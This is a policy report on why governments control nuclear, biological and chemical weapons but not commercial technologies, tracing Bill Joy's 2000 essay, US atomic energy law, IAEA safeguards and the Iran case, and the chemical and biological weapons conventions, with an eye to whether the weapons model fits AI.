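# Why governments control nuclear, biological and chemical weapons but not market-driven technologies, and whether the weapons model fits AI

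## What is the contrast between state-controlled weapons and market-driven technologies?

Governments ran the programmes that built nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, national laws bar private people and companies from owning them, and treaties restrict what governments themselves may do with them. Almost no other technology has this legal position. Companies develop most other powerful technologies, sell them to whoever will pay, and deal with regulators along the way or afterwards.

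Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), published in *Wired*, is a widely read statement of this contrast. Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and had earlier developed the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. The essay was newsworthy largely because of his standing in the industry. Markoff (2000), reporting on it just before publication, observed that such warnings had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream.

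The essay contrasts the nuclear, biological and chemical (NBC) technologies behind the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction with genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics (GNR). Joy counted intelligent machines under robotics. If governments could control the weapons only because the work began in their own laboratories, the same methods may not work for AI, where companies lead. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry alone, and one to academia.

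### Joy's argument

According to Joy, building a nuclear weapon required, "at least for a time", raw materials that were effectively unavailable and information that governments guarded closely. Biological and chemical weapons programmes "tended to require large-scale activities". Joy hedged both claims, but they suggest that a person working alone could not get far in building any of these weapons.

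Joy thought people could misuse genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) without large facilities or rare materials, because knowledge alone would be enough. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", meaning harm on the scale of the old weapons done by individuals or small groups. Uranium has to be mined and refined, whereas anyone can copy an idea and nobody can recall it afterwards. Joy's example came from Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist driven insane by the murder of his family makes and releases a contagious disease that kills selectively. Joy thought it lucky that Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people in a 17-year bombing campaign, had been a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

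Joy treated self-replication as the greatest danger. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered organism, nanoscale machine or robot might make copies of itself.

- In genetics this is already how the technology works, since genetic engineers use the machinery of the cell to copy their designs.
- In nanotechnology the worry concerned "assemblers", hypothetical machines that would build products at the molecular level. Joy thought the enabling breakthrough quite likely within 20 years. He took from the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler the scenario known as "gray goo", in which tough artificial replicators spread faster than living things and destroy the biosphere.
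- In robotics he expected that by 2030 engineers could build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought that might suffice for an intelligent robot, and from there it was "only a small step" to robots that make copies of themselves.

If any of this is right, the quantity released matters much less than it does with explosives or nerve gas, and a laboratory accident could cause as much harm as once required an arsenal.

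NBC technologies, Joy wrote, "were and are largely military", and governments developed them in their own laboratories. GNR technologies have obvious commercial uses and were being developed "almost exclusively by corporate enterprises". That development was well advanced, as the US Department of Agriculture had already approved about 50 genetically engineered crops for unlimited release, and more than half of the world's soybeans carried genes from other forms of life. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, had at least begun with an enemy in view, although Joy believed that momentum carried them on after Germany's defeat. GNR developers had no such enemy and were driven by profit, global competition and curiosity, and he saw no profit for anyone in publicising the dangers. Markoff's report highlighted Joy's point that the new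 technologies would be harder to control because the commercial sector, not the military, was behind most of them.

The essay treats two claims as one, though either can be true without the other. The claim about materials concerns who could misuse a technology, while the claim about ownership concerns who could stop its development. If companies sell a product freely but only a vast factory can make it, the product is commercial, yet a lone attacker could not make it. A recipe for a pathogen written in an army laboratory is a government product, but if it leaks, anyone with the skill can follow it. Joy's forecast is so dark because he expected GNR to be both easy to misuse and hard to stop.

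### Relinquishment

Joy gave no estimate of his own for the likelihood of disaster. He cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, a reputed optimist, who gave humanity "a better than even chance" of surviving. He then considered possible ways out. Colonising space would leave most people behind, and the danger might well follow the colonists. Defensive shields would be about as dangerous as the threats they guarded against. For example, the nanotechnology that Drexler had proposed as a kind of immune system for the biosphere might attack the biosphere itself.

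That left what Joy called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". The proposal was radical because it would limit research as well as products, and Joy conceded that this conflicted with a long-standing commitment to open inquiry.

Joy's evidence that relinquishment could work came from weapons. The United States had abandoned its development of biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions. Joy described the reasoning as self-interested: the weapons would take an enormous effort to create, but hostile states or terrorists could then duplicate them easily, so the country was safer if it never did the work. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 turned this kind of restraint into treaty commitments. However, the United States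 was closing its own programme, whereas relinquishing a GNR technology would require governments to close programmes belonging to other people. Joy acknowledged that the main task would be to apply the method to fields "naturally much more commercial than military".

He proposed supporting it with inspections and professional ethics. The inspections would follow the model of the biological weapons regime on an unprecedented scale, covering computer networks as well as physical sites. Companies would resist exposing their secrets, so he suggested new protections for intellectual property in return. He considered inspection harder than the task governments faced in 1945 because, in his view, nuclear technology then divided reasonably well into civil and military uses and radioactivity was easy to measure. Scientists and engineers would also adopt a code of ethics resembling the Hippocratic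 oath and report violations even at great personal sacrifice.

Joy called verification a difficult problem "but not an unsolvable one". He sounded less sure when he told Markoff by telephone that he doubted anyone could rein in these advances in the commercial world. Other technologists disputed the premise from the start. Nathan Myhrvold of Microsoft, for example, replied that people had made apocalyptic predictions for as long as there had been technology.

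### Three meanings of "government-controlled"

Government control of a technology can mean that governments develop it, that the law limits who may possess it, or that states have made treaty commitments about it. Joy's contrast is mostly about development, whereas proposals to treat a new technology "like nuclear weapons" are often about possession or treaties.

Nuclear weapons closely fit Joy's description of who pays for and carries out development, since national laboratories such as Los Alamos did the research and kept the results secret for as long as they could.

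Governments have two main legal ways of restricting possession of a technology. Under a state monopoly, only the government may own or operate it. Under licensing, private parties may do so with the government's permission and on its conditions, as the companies that run nuclear power stations in the United States do. *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) drew on both ideas. It required every state to pass and enforce laws forbidding any "non-State actor" to make, acquire, possess, transport or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also required states to control "related materials", meaning the materials, equipment and technology that could go into such weapons, without requiring a general ban on them. States must account for these items, protect them physically, police their borders and control exports, including by checking who the end user is. Many of these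 items are dual-use, with both civilian and military applications, and the Security Council affirmed that its measures should not hamper peaceful cooperation.

The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or body "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". A private contractor that makes warhead parts for its own government therefore does not violate the resolution, and a state can keep its monopoly on a weapon while private companies do a good deal of the manufacturing. The Security Council adopted the resolution, which binds all states, only in April 2004, four years after Joy's essay.

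Treaties are the third sense, and here the weapons differ from one another. Taking each weapon across all three senses:

- Nuclear weapons: governments developed them, no private party may hold them on its own account, and the main treaty leaves five states in lawful possession while forbidding them to its other members.
- Biological weapons: governments ran the large weapons programmes, but hospitals, universities and companies lawfully work with many of the same organisms, and the 1972 convention forbids the weapons to all its members alike.
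- Chemical weapons: private industry makes many of the ingredients for ordinary purposes, and the 1993 convention forbids the weapons to all its members, with a standing body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, to carry out inspections.

One kind of control can also be absent while others remain. India and Pakistan never joined the main nuclear treaty, so it does not prohibit them from having nuclear weapons, but private citizens in both countries still may not own them. When the United States withdrew in 2019 from its treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles, it removed a legal limit on its own government but did not give American companies the right to own such missiles.

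### Arms control, non-proliferation and verification

Specialists call agreements of this third kind arms control. *Arms Control at a Crossroads* (Larsen and Smith, 2024) defines it as an arrangement among political entities, typically states, to "regulate some aspect of their military capability or potential". The wording has hardly changed in sixty years. Michael Krepon's *Defining Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) gathers early definitions, including nearly the same phrase from a 1961 essay by Robert Bowie. He thought the most influential definition was the one by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, also from 1961, which rests on the observation that enemies have some interests in common. Both sides want to avoid a war neither intends, reduce the cost and risks of competing over weapons, and limit the violence if war comes anyway.

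Disarmament is more ambitious than arms control because it seeks to eliminate a whole class of weapons. The biological and chemical weapons conventions meet that standard because both mandate elimination, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2022). Most nuclear agreements have been less ambitious. Even modest limits make a government's security depend partly on the cooperation of a likely adversary, which is why Larsen and Smith call the approach counterintuitive. The Congressional Research Service reports that American critics often argue that, without strict enforcement, the United States will comply while others cheat.

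Classic arms control binds states and concerns their armed forces. Joy's relinquishment would extend to companies and civilian research, so in addition to a treaty, each government would need domestic laws, whether licensing or prohibition, to make its own firms comply.

Non-proliferation has the narrower aim of stopping more states or groups from acquiring a weapon that some already have. Its central text is the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* of 1968, which all but four countries had joined by 2022. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five promise not to pass the weapons on or help others to get them, and the remaining members promise never to make or acquire them. All parties promise to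 negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. In exchange, every party keeps an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Any party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

A promise of this kind is worth little if nobody can check it. The UN Digital Library's entry *Verification* defines the term as measures for determining whether the parties to an agreement are complying with it. Under the NPT these measures are called safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects civil nuclear programmes, applies them in the states that have renounced nuclear weapons. Safeguards cover all "source or special fissionable material", in practice chiefly uranium and plutonium, in all of those states' peaceful nuclear activities, and are meant to detect any diversion of it to weapons. Inspectors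 can weigh this material and compare the result with the records. Joy feared that they would have nothing comparable to weigh in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics.

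## How did nuclear technology come under government control, and how does that control work?

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938 while doing fairly ordinary chemistry rather than weapons research, and they published within weeks. For the next year or so, the physicists who understood the result decided for themselves what to do about it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, asked colleagues to keep their findings quiet, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports Katja Grace's conclusion that Szilard's campaign had limited or ambiguous success at best, although it probably contributed to stricter censorship later.

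Fission came under government control mostly because fissile material is expensive to produce. Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, and about 0.7 percent uranium-235, which can. The two are chemically identical, so a plant has to separate them by mass, which differs by only about one percent. Plutonium, the alternative, barely exists in nature, so operators make it by irradiating uranium in a reactor and then dissolving the fuel to extract it. Producing either material requires a very large factory.

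The US Army took charge of the work in 1942, in what became the Manhattan Project, and had spent about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. More than four-fifths of this went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, and Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb, took about 4 percent. A company would probably not have spent this much of its own money on a product that might not work and had only one possible customer.

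Uranium ore also seemed scarce at the time. The richest known deposit was the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. Its owners had shipped more than a thousand tons of ore to a warehouse on Staten Island in 1940, and the U.S. Army bought that ore. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up a joint trust to buy as much of the world's remaining uranium and thorium as they could.

### What the contractors did

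Joy's description of weapons as "developed in government laboratories" is only about half right for the Manhattan Project. The government paid, owned the plants and made the decisions, but private firms did most of the engineering. DuPont designed, built and ran the Hanford reactors for its costs plus a one-dollar fee. Tennessee Eastman, part of Kodak, operated the electromagnetic separation plant at Oak Ridge, and Union Carbide operated the gaseous diffusion plant next to it. Even Los Alamos had a contractor, the University of California.

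Companies were deeply involved in making the bomb, but they had no right to own the result, sell it or continue the work without the government.

Secrecy was a less effective control than government ownership. Hatz cites Toby Ord's account of how Soviet spying undermined the project's security. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet test, in August 1949, used a nearly identical design. Even so, the Soviet Union needed four years after Hiroshima to build its bomb. David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) suggests that espionage saved a year or two and that the supply of uranium largely determined how long the work took. If that is right, most of the delay came from the shortage of uranium rather than from secrecy, since the design leaked almost at once.

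### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which President Truman signed on 1 August, turned the wartime arrangement into permanent law. It moved the programme from the Army to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission became the "exclusive owner" of all plants for making fissionable material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), except research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. It also took ownership of the material itself, existing or future, and compensated anyone who already owned some.

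The controls tightened as a substance got closer to being usable in a bomb:

- Private companies could mine uranium ore, but needed a licence to transfer it once it was out of the ground.
- Researchers and hospitals could borrow fissionable material, though never enough for a weapon, and the Commission kept the title.
- Radioactive by-products went to laboratories and hospitals on fairly easy terms.
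- Nobody could make a nuclear weapon without the Commission's authority, and the Commission itself needed the President's express consent, renewed at least once a year.

In the terms of the previous section, these controls range from a state monopoly to licensing. The Commission could still hire contractors to produce fissionable material in plants it owned, provided that they accepted frequent inspections, followed its security rules and got permission before subcontracting.

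The Act's information rules were stranger, because they made nuclear data secret by default. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, unless the Commission decided that publication would do no harm. Under ordinary classification, a document becomes secret only when an official marks it as such. Lawyers later called nuclear information "born secret", since a physicist working alone on a new bomb design would create restricted data simply by writing it down. Passing it on with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty. The Act also abolished patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for making fissionable material, which removed a common commercial reason for doing the work.

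The secrecy rule may be hard to enforce against people outside the system. In 1979 the government obtained an injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, then dropped the case after another publication printed similar material. The courts never settled whether the rule is constitutional.

### Power companies and the Commission's double role

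The 1946 Act was poorly suited to electricity generation. A utility could not own its fuel, and much of what it needed to know was secret. It could not get a licence for a power reactor until the Commission had reported to Congress on the likely social, economic and international effects and Congress had then been in session for 90 days. By 1954 Britain and the Soviet Union were building power reactors, and American companies wanted to build them too.

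The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, dated 30 August, allowed companies to own reactors, and even plants able to produce fissionable material, under a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission. The government kept title to "special nuclear material", essentially plutonium and enriched uranium. A licensee held the fuel on the government's terms, could not transfer the licence freely, and received a fair price for any new material its reactor produced. One licence condition was that no user would be able to build an atomic weapon. In August 1964, Congress allowed licensed companies to own their fuel as well.

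By then the state had allowed private ownership of reactors and fuel and released much of the information. It kept the weapons and the power to decide who could hold nuclear material and how much. Private ownership proved compatible with the state's monopoly on weapons. This is relevant to commercial technologies because it suggests that licensing can achieve much of what state ownership did, at least for a substance that inspectors can count.

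The weakness was that the licensing body had two conflicting aims. The 1954 Act told the Commission to encourage "widespread participation" in atomic energy and also to protect the public from it. In 1956 the Commission's safety advisers reported that they did not have enough information to be confident that Fermi 1, a fast reactor proposed for a site near Detroit, would be safe there. The Commission issued a construction permit anyway, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961. In 1966 part of the reactor's fuel melted, without serious harm to the public.

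By the early 1970s, critics in and out of Congress were arguing that the Atomic Energy Commission could not be trusted to judge reactors because it had a stake in selling them. Congress dissolved the Commission in 1974 and, as EBSCO's *Atomic Energy Commission Is Established* recounts, divided its functions between new regulatory and research bodies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, while a separate agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, took over research and weapons production.

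### The attempt at international ownership

While Congress was nationalising the technology, American officials were also proposing to put it under international control. A committee led by Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, had asked a panel of consultants to work out how this might operate. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, chaired the panel, and J. Robert Oppenheimer supplied much of the thinking. The resulting Acheson-Lilienthal report was published in March 1946.

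The central argument of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report is about what inspectors can see. If nations may run enrichment plants and reactors for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to decide whether a plant is being used lawfully, even though it looks the same either way and a government can change its mind overnight. Lilienthal's panel wanted to remove this ambiguity by giving all "dangerous" activities to an international Atomic Development Authority. If only the Authority may enrich uranium, any national enrichment plant is a violation, and inspectors need only establish that it exists.

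The Authority would have owned or leased the world's uranium and thorium mines, owned and run the plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium, and done the research on nuclear explosives. Nations and companies could have pursued "safe" activities under its licence, such as making medical isotopes and running small research reactors, or power reactors whose fuel had been made hard to use in a bomb. The panel was too optimistic about the safety of those power reactors. The Authority would also have spread its plants between countries, so that a government seizing those on its territory would gain no decisive lead and would alert the others.

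Truman appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American position, and Baruch put a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. The Baruch Plan kept the Authority's monopoly over making fissionable material but was less definite about whether it would own mines, giving it "dominion" over ores. Baruch added that violators would face swift and certain punishment, and that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working.

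The Soviet Union replied five days later by proposing the opposite order, which was to ban the bomb, destroy existing weapons within three months and discuss controls afterwards. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never carried out because the Soviet Union did not agree to it.

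There are several explanations for the failure. Hatz summarises two:

- Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The sequence supports this. Soviet territory would have been open to inspection while the United States still had bombs, and if the scheme had collapsed halfway, the Americans would still have known how to build more.
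- Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe describe a wider erosion of support, through the emerging Cold War, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and political manoeuvring in Washington.

A bleaker view is that no plan could have worked, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and would not have admitted foreign inspectors on any terms. Some of Baruch's critics instead blamed the veto clause. The veto seems the weakest explanation, because Soviet diplomats objected to international ownership itself, which they treated as interference in their economy.

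The American position was at least partly sincere. Congress left room for a deal in the 1946 Act by providing that any later treaty on atomic energy would override conflicting parts of the Act. But the Act also banned the exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The Soviet government could easily have seen this ban as a reason for distrust. There were probably no terms that both governments would have accepted in 1946, however well a proposal was drafted.

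### The Non-Proliferation Treaty bargain

International control returned in a weaker form. President Eisenhower proposed an international agency for peaceful nuclear energy in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957. The IAEA helps countries use nuclear technology and checks that they are not using it for weapons, a double role somewhat like the Atomic Energy Commission's. It does not own mines or run enrichment plants for the world.

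The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, gave the agency most of its inspection work. Five states kept their nuclear weapons and promised to negotiate towards disarmament, while the others agreed not to acquire any in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty therefore restricted the superpowers much less than it restricted other countries. Boudreaux and colleagues, in Hatz's summary, think it succeeded where the Baruch Plan failed because the superpowers could by then destroy each other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading.

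Many governments resented this. India refused to join, arguing that the treaty permanently divided the world by which states were allowed to have the bomb, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. Members without nuclear weapons have long complained that the five nuclear-weapon states have not kept their commitment on disarmament.

The treaty also allows the arrangement that Lilienthal's panel had warned against. A member may enrich uranium or separate plutonium on its own soil, as long as it declares the work and lets inspectors in. It can therefore get quite close to a weapon lawfully, and may then withdraw on three months' notice. This control works only if inspectors notice a diversion in time for other governments to respond.

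### How safeguards work

The IAEA's reports on Iran show in unusual detail how the control process works for a state without nuclear weapons, because they set out what each step should have produced but did not.

1. **Declaration.** The state signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, reports all its nuclear material and supplies the design of every facility. Iran has declared 22 facilities and one smaller location. Under the original rule a state normally had to send the design of a new plant at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The current rule requires it as soon as the state decides to build.
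2. **Material accounting.** Each plant keeps a ledger of what comes in, what goes out and what is on site, and the government sends regular reports to the agency. From time to time the operator takes a physical inventory.
3. **Seals and cameras.** Inspectors cannot be everywhere, so they fix tamper-evident seals to containers and leave cameras running. If a seal is intact, they do not need to measure the contents again. The agency calls this "continuity of knowledge", and once it is lost, inspectors have to re-establish what is there.
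4. **Inspection.** Inspectors compare the ledger with the government's reports, count and weigh items, take samples for laboratory analysis and check that the building still matches its declared design. In states that have accepted an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement available since 1997, they also get broader access to information and to places outside the declared facilities.
5. **Referral.** If something does not add up and the state cannot explain it, the Director General reports to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The Board can find the state in non-compliance and refer it to the UN Security Council. The agency has almost no power to punish anyone itself, and in the Security Council any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions.

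The accounting in step 2 comes down to one subtraction. Over any period,

$$\text{MUF} = (B + R) - (S + E)$$

where $B$ is the material on site at the beginning, $R$ is what the plant received or produced, $S$ is what it shipped out and $E$ is what the operator finds at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". If every measurement were perfect and nobody had taken anything, it would be zero.

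Accounting for nuclear material is easy at an ordinary power station, because the fuel comes in sealed assemblies that inspectors can count. It is much harder at a plant that handles plutonium as a liquid or powder, because some sticks to the pipes and every measurement is slightly off. The International Atomic Energy Agency judges the results against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg, which allows for losses in manufacture. Critics have long called that too high, because the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg.

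If a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the error can be as large as 8 kg, which is one significant quantity.

Suppose 8 kg is the standard deviation of the yearly balance. If the inspectors tolerate a false alarm in one year out of 20, they must set the alarm at about 13 kg. A theft of 8 kg would then set it off only about a quarter of the time. To catch that theft 95 percent of the time with the same rate of false alarms, they would need to cut the standard deviation to about 2.4 kg, or 0.3 percent.

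Closing the books every month makes a sudden theft easier to detect. The plant handles about 67 kg in a month, and 1 percent of this is only 0.7 kg, so a loss of 8 kg at once would stand out clearly (ignoring errors in measuring the inventory). But someone who took 0.7 kg a month could go unnoticed. Random errors partly cancel over a year, but if a badly calibrated instrument is wrong in the same direction every month, the errors again add up to 8 kg. The problem is greater at larger plants. Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant has a design capacity of about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, ten times the 800 kg in this example, so a 1 percent error there would be ten significant quantities.

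To take the difference, a state would also have to get the plutonium past the cameras, the seals and the people watching the exits. But accounting alone gives less assurance than many people imagine, even for a material that is rare, radioactive and easy to identify. A proposed "IAEA for AI" would also need some equivalent of these other safeguards.

### The record

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Five are recognised as nuclear powers by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Of the other four, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea is the only country to have joined, left and tested a weapon. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined in 1991. It is hard to say how much credit the treaty deserves, because American security guarantees and the cost of a weapons programme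 also held countries back.

The IAEA's inspection work is large by the standards of arms control. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and bought over 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). By the middle of that year, it had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states.

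The agency's conclusions are narrower than these totals suggest. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that for 61 states the agency could conclude only that declared material had stayed in peaceful use, because it was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared material. It reached the same limited conclusion for another 31 states, which had no Additional Protocol in force. It could draw no conclusion about three treaty members that had not yet brought the required agreements into force. India, Israel and Pakistan accept inspections only of particular items and sites.

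The main failures happened in different ways, and only some of them were failures of inspection:

- **Iraq** ran a secret enrichment programme in the 1980s alongside the sites it had declared. Inspectors had been checking the declared material, and discovered the extent of the rest only after the 1991 Gulf War. The Additional Protocol was largely a response to this.
- **North Korea** is closer to a success for the inspectors. In 1992 their samples showed that its declaration about plutonium did not add up, and the Board referred the case to the Security Council the next year. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had plenty of warning and could not agree on anything that would stop it.
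- **Syria** was building what the agency later judged very likely to have been an undeclared reactor when Israel bombed the site in 2007. The Board found Syria in non-compliance in 2011. It took until August 2026 for a new Syrian government to agree with the agency on practical steps to settle the remaining questions, according to Hadawe (2026), in *Syria, IAEA agree on steps to resolve outstanding safeguards issues*, a report by the Syrian state news agency.

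Iran is now the most serious case. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) describes the sequence of events. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several sites. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, the United States joined on 22 June, and the agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the agency agreed in September on how to resume cooperation, but on 20 November the Board passed another resolution and Iran declared the agreement void. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026.

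Before the first attacks, the agency estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. No other treaty member without nuclear weapons has produced uranium enriched to that level. At 60 percent enrichment, the stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, a little over ten times the significant quantity of 25 kg for highly enriched uranium. The agency does not know where the material is now. Satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it, but Iran did not let inspectors in.

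Bomb damage does not explain all of this. By the agency's count, the June 2025 attacks left 13 declared facilities untouched. The agency had resumed some verification work in Iran before the attacks of February 2026 stopped it again. From then until early June 2026, Iran let inspectors into only the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Five months later, Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that Bushehr was again the only place inspected in the latest quarter, and that the United States, Britain, France and Germany had accused Iran of "stonewalling".

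Iran responds that attacks and continuing threats have made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The IAEA rejects this and maintains that no state can suspend its agreement under any circumstances. But Iran has a point that other governments will notice, because two nuclear-armed states bombed these facilities after Iran had opened them to inspection. The counterargument is that Iran was already in breach and had a stockpile with little plausible civilian use. Both points can be true, but a government deciding how much to show inspectors may well give more weight to the bombing.

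The dispute also prevented the treaty's five-yearly review conference from agreeing on a final document in May 2026. The United States insisted that the document say Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). It was the third conference in a row to end without an agreed document, and its president, Do Hung Viet, called the outcome "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, interprets the failure more narrowly, as the third deadlock over a single regional issue and a reason to keep such issues from dominating the conferences. The treaty's obligations remain in force when a conference fails, and its members still expressed general support for it in New York. Inspections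 continue almost everywhere else, including in Ukraine, where the agency reached a conclusion for 2025 despite the war, according to the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna.

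## How are chemical and biological weapons controlled when the industries behind them are private?

Governments have banned chemical and biological weapons but left the industries that could make them in private hands. They brought nuclear weapons under control largely by taking charge of the material, but they could not do the same with chemicals and microbes, because chemical companies supply nearly every other industry and drug companies grow microbes to make medicines and vaccines. Anyone enforcing the bans therefore has to distinguish weapons plants from ordinary ones.

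### German dye companies and the Geneva Protocol

Large-scale gas warfare grew out of the commercial dye industry. In 1914 German companies such as BASF, Bayer and Hoechst made most of the world's synthetic dyes and already handled chlorine and other toxic chemicals in bulk. The chemist Fritz Haber, who ran a research institute in Berlin, organised the German army's release of chlorine near Ypres in Belgium on 22 April 1915, and the dye companies supplied the gas. Carl Duisberg, the head of Bayer, had been working on irritant shells for the army since autumn 1914. Both sides were soon using gas. They had tried 17 agents by the end of the war, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the U.S. Congress.

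This fits rather poorly with Joy's picture of weapons as products of government laboratories. The state was the only customer, but the companies had the factories and most of the chemists.

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) forbade Germany to make or import poison gas and required it to disclose how it had produced its wartime supply. The dye works stayed open because they also made commercial goods. Victor Lefebure, a British gas officer, argued in *The Riddle of the Rhine* (1921) that a country with a large dye industry could still make chemical weapons, whatever treaties it signed. He proposed spreading dye production to other countries, which would also benefit Germany's competitors.

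The Geneva Protocol of 1925 avoided the problem of controlling private industry by banning only the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Governments could still develop, make and stockpile them. Many joined on condition that they could retaliate in kind, so for them the Protocol was closer to a promise not to use the weapons first. Although it required almost nothing of industry, American companies that had made gas during the First World War lobbied successfully against it in the Senate, and the United States did not ratify it until 1975.

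Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan, which had not ratified the Protocol, used it in China. The armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War did not use their stockpiles in combat, probably more from fear of retaliation than because of the Protocol. By then Germany also had nerve agents. A chemist at IG Farben, the company formed by the merger of the big dye makers, had discovered the first one in 1936 while looking for insecticides, not weapons for the government.

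### Why the United States gave up biological weapons

President Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defensive work such as vaccines. The following February he extended the policy to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. On chemical weapons, he promised only that the United States would not use them first.

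Nixon's public reason was that biological weapons have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might start global epidemics. Jonathan Tucker's history of the decision, *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), describes some more practical considerations:

- Many officials doubted that the weapons were useful. They act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own side.
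- The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.
- American research might show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson pressed this argument on the White House, and it is close to the reasoning that Joy later admired.
- The administration was under pressure over herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, and over a 1968 nerve-agent test in Utah that had apparently killed thousands of sheep.

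The decision is good evidence that a government will drop a weapon it does not expect to need. It is weaker evidence about profitable technologies, because the Army closed its weapons work, chiefly at Fort Detrick in Maryland and Pine Bluff in Arkansas, without any company losing a civilian product.

### The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members may never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire microbes or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The ban therefore depends on purpose. A vaccine company could grow the same organism as a weapons plant without breaking the treaty.

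The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000) points out that many of the governments negotiating the convention thought biological weapons had little military value. The Soviet Union was also unwilling to have foreign inspectors on its territory. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto.

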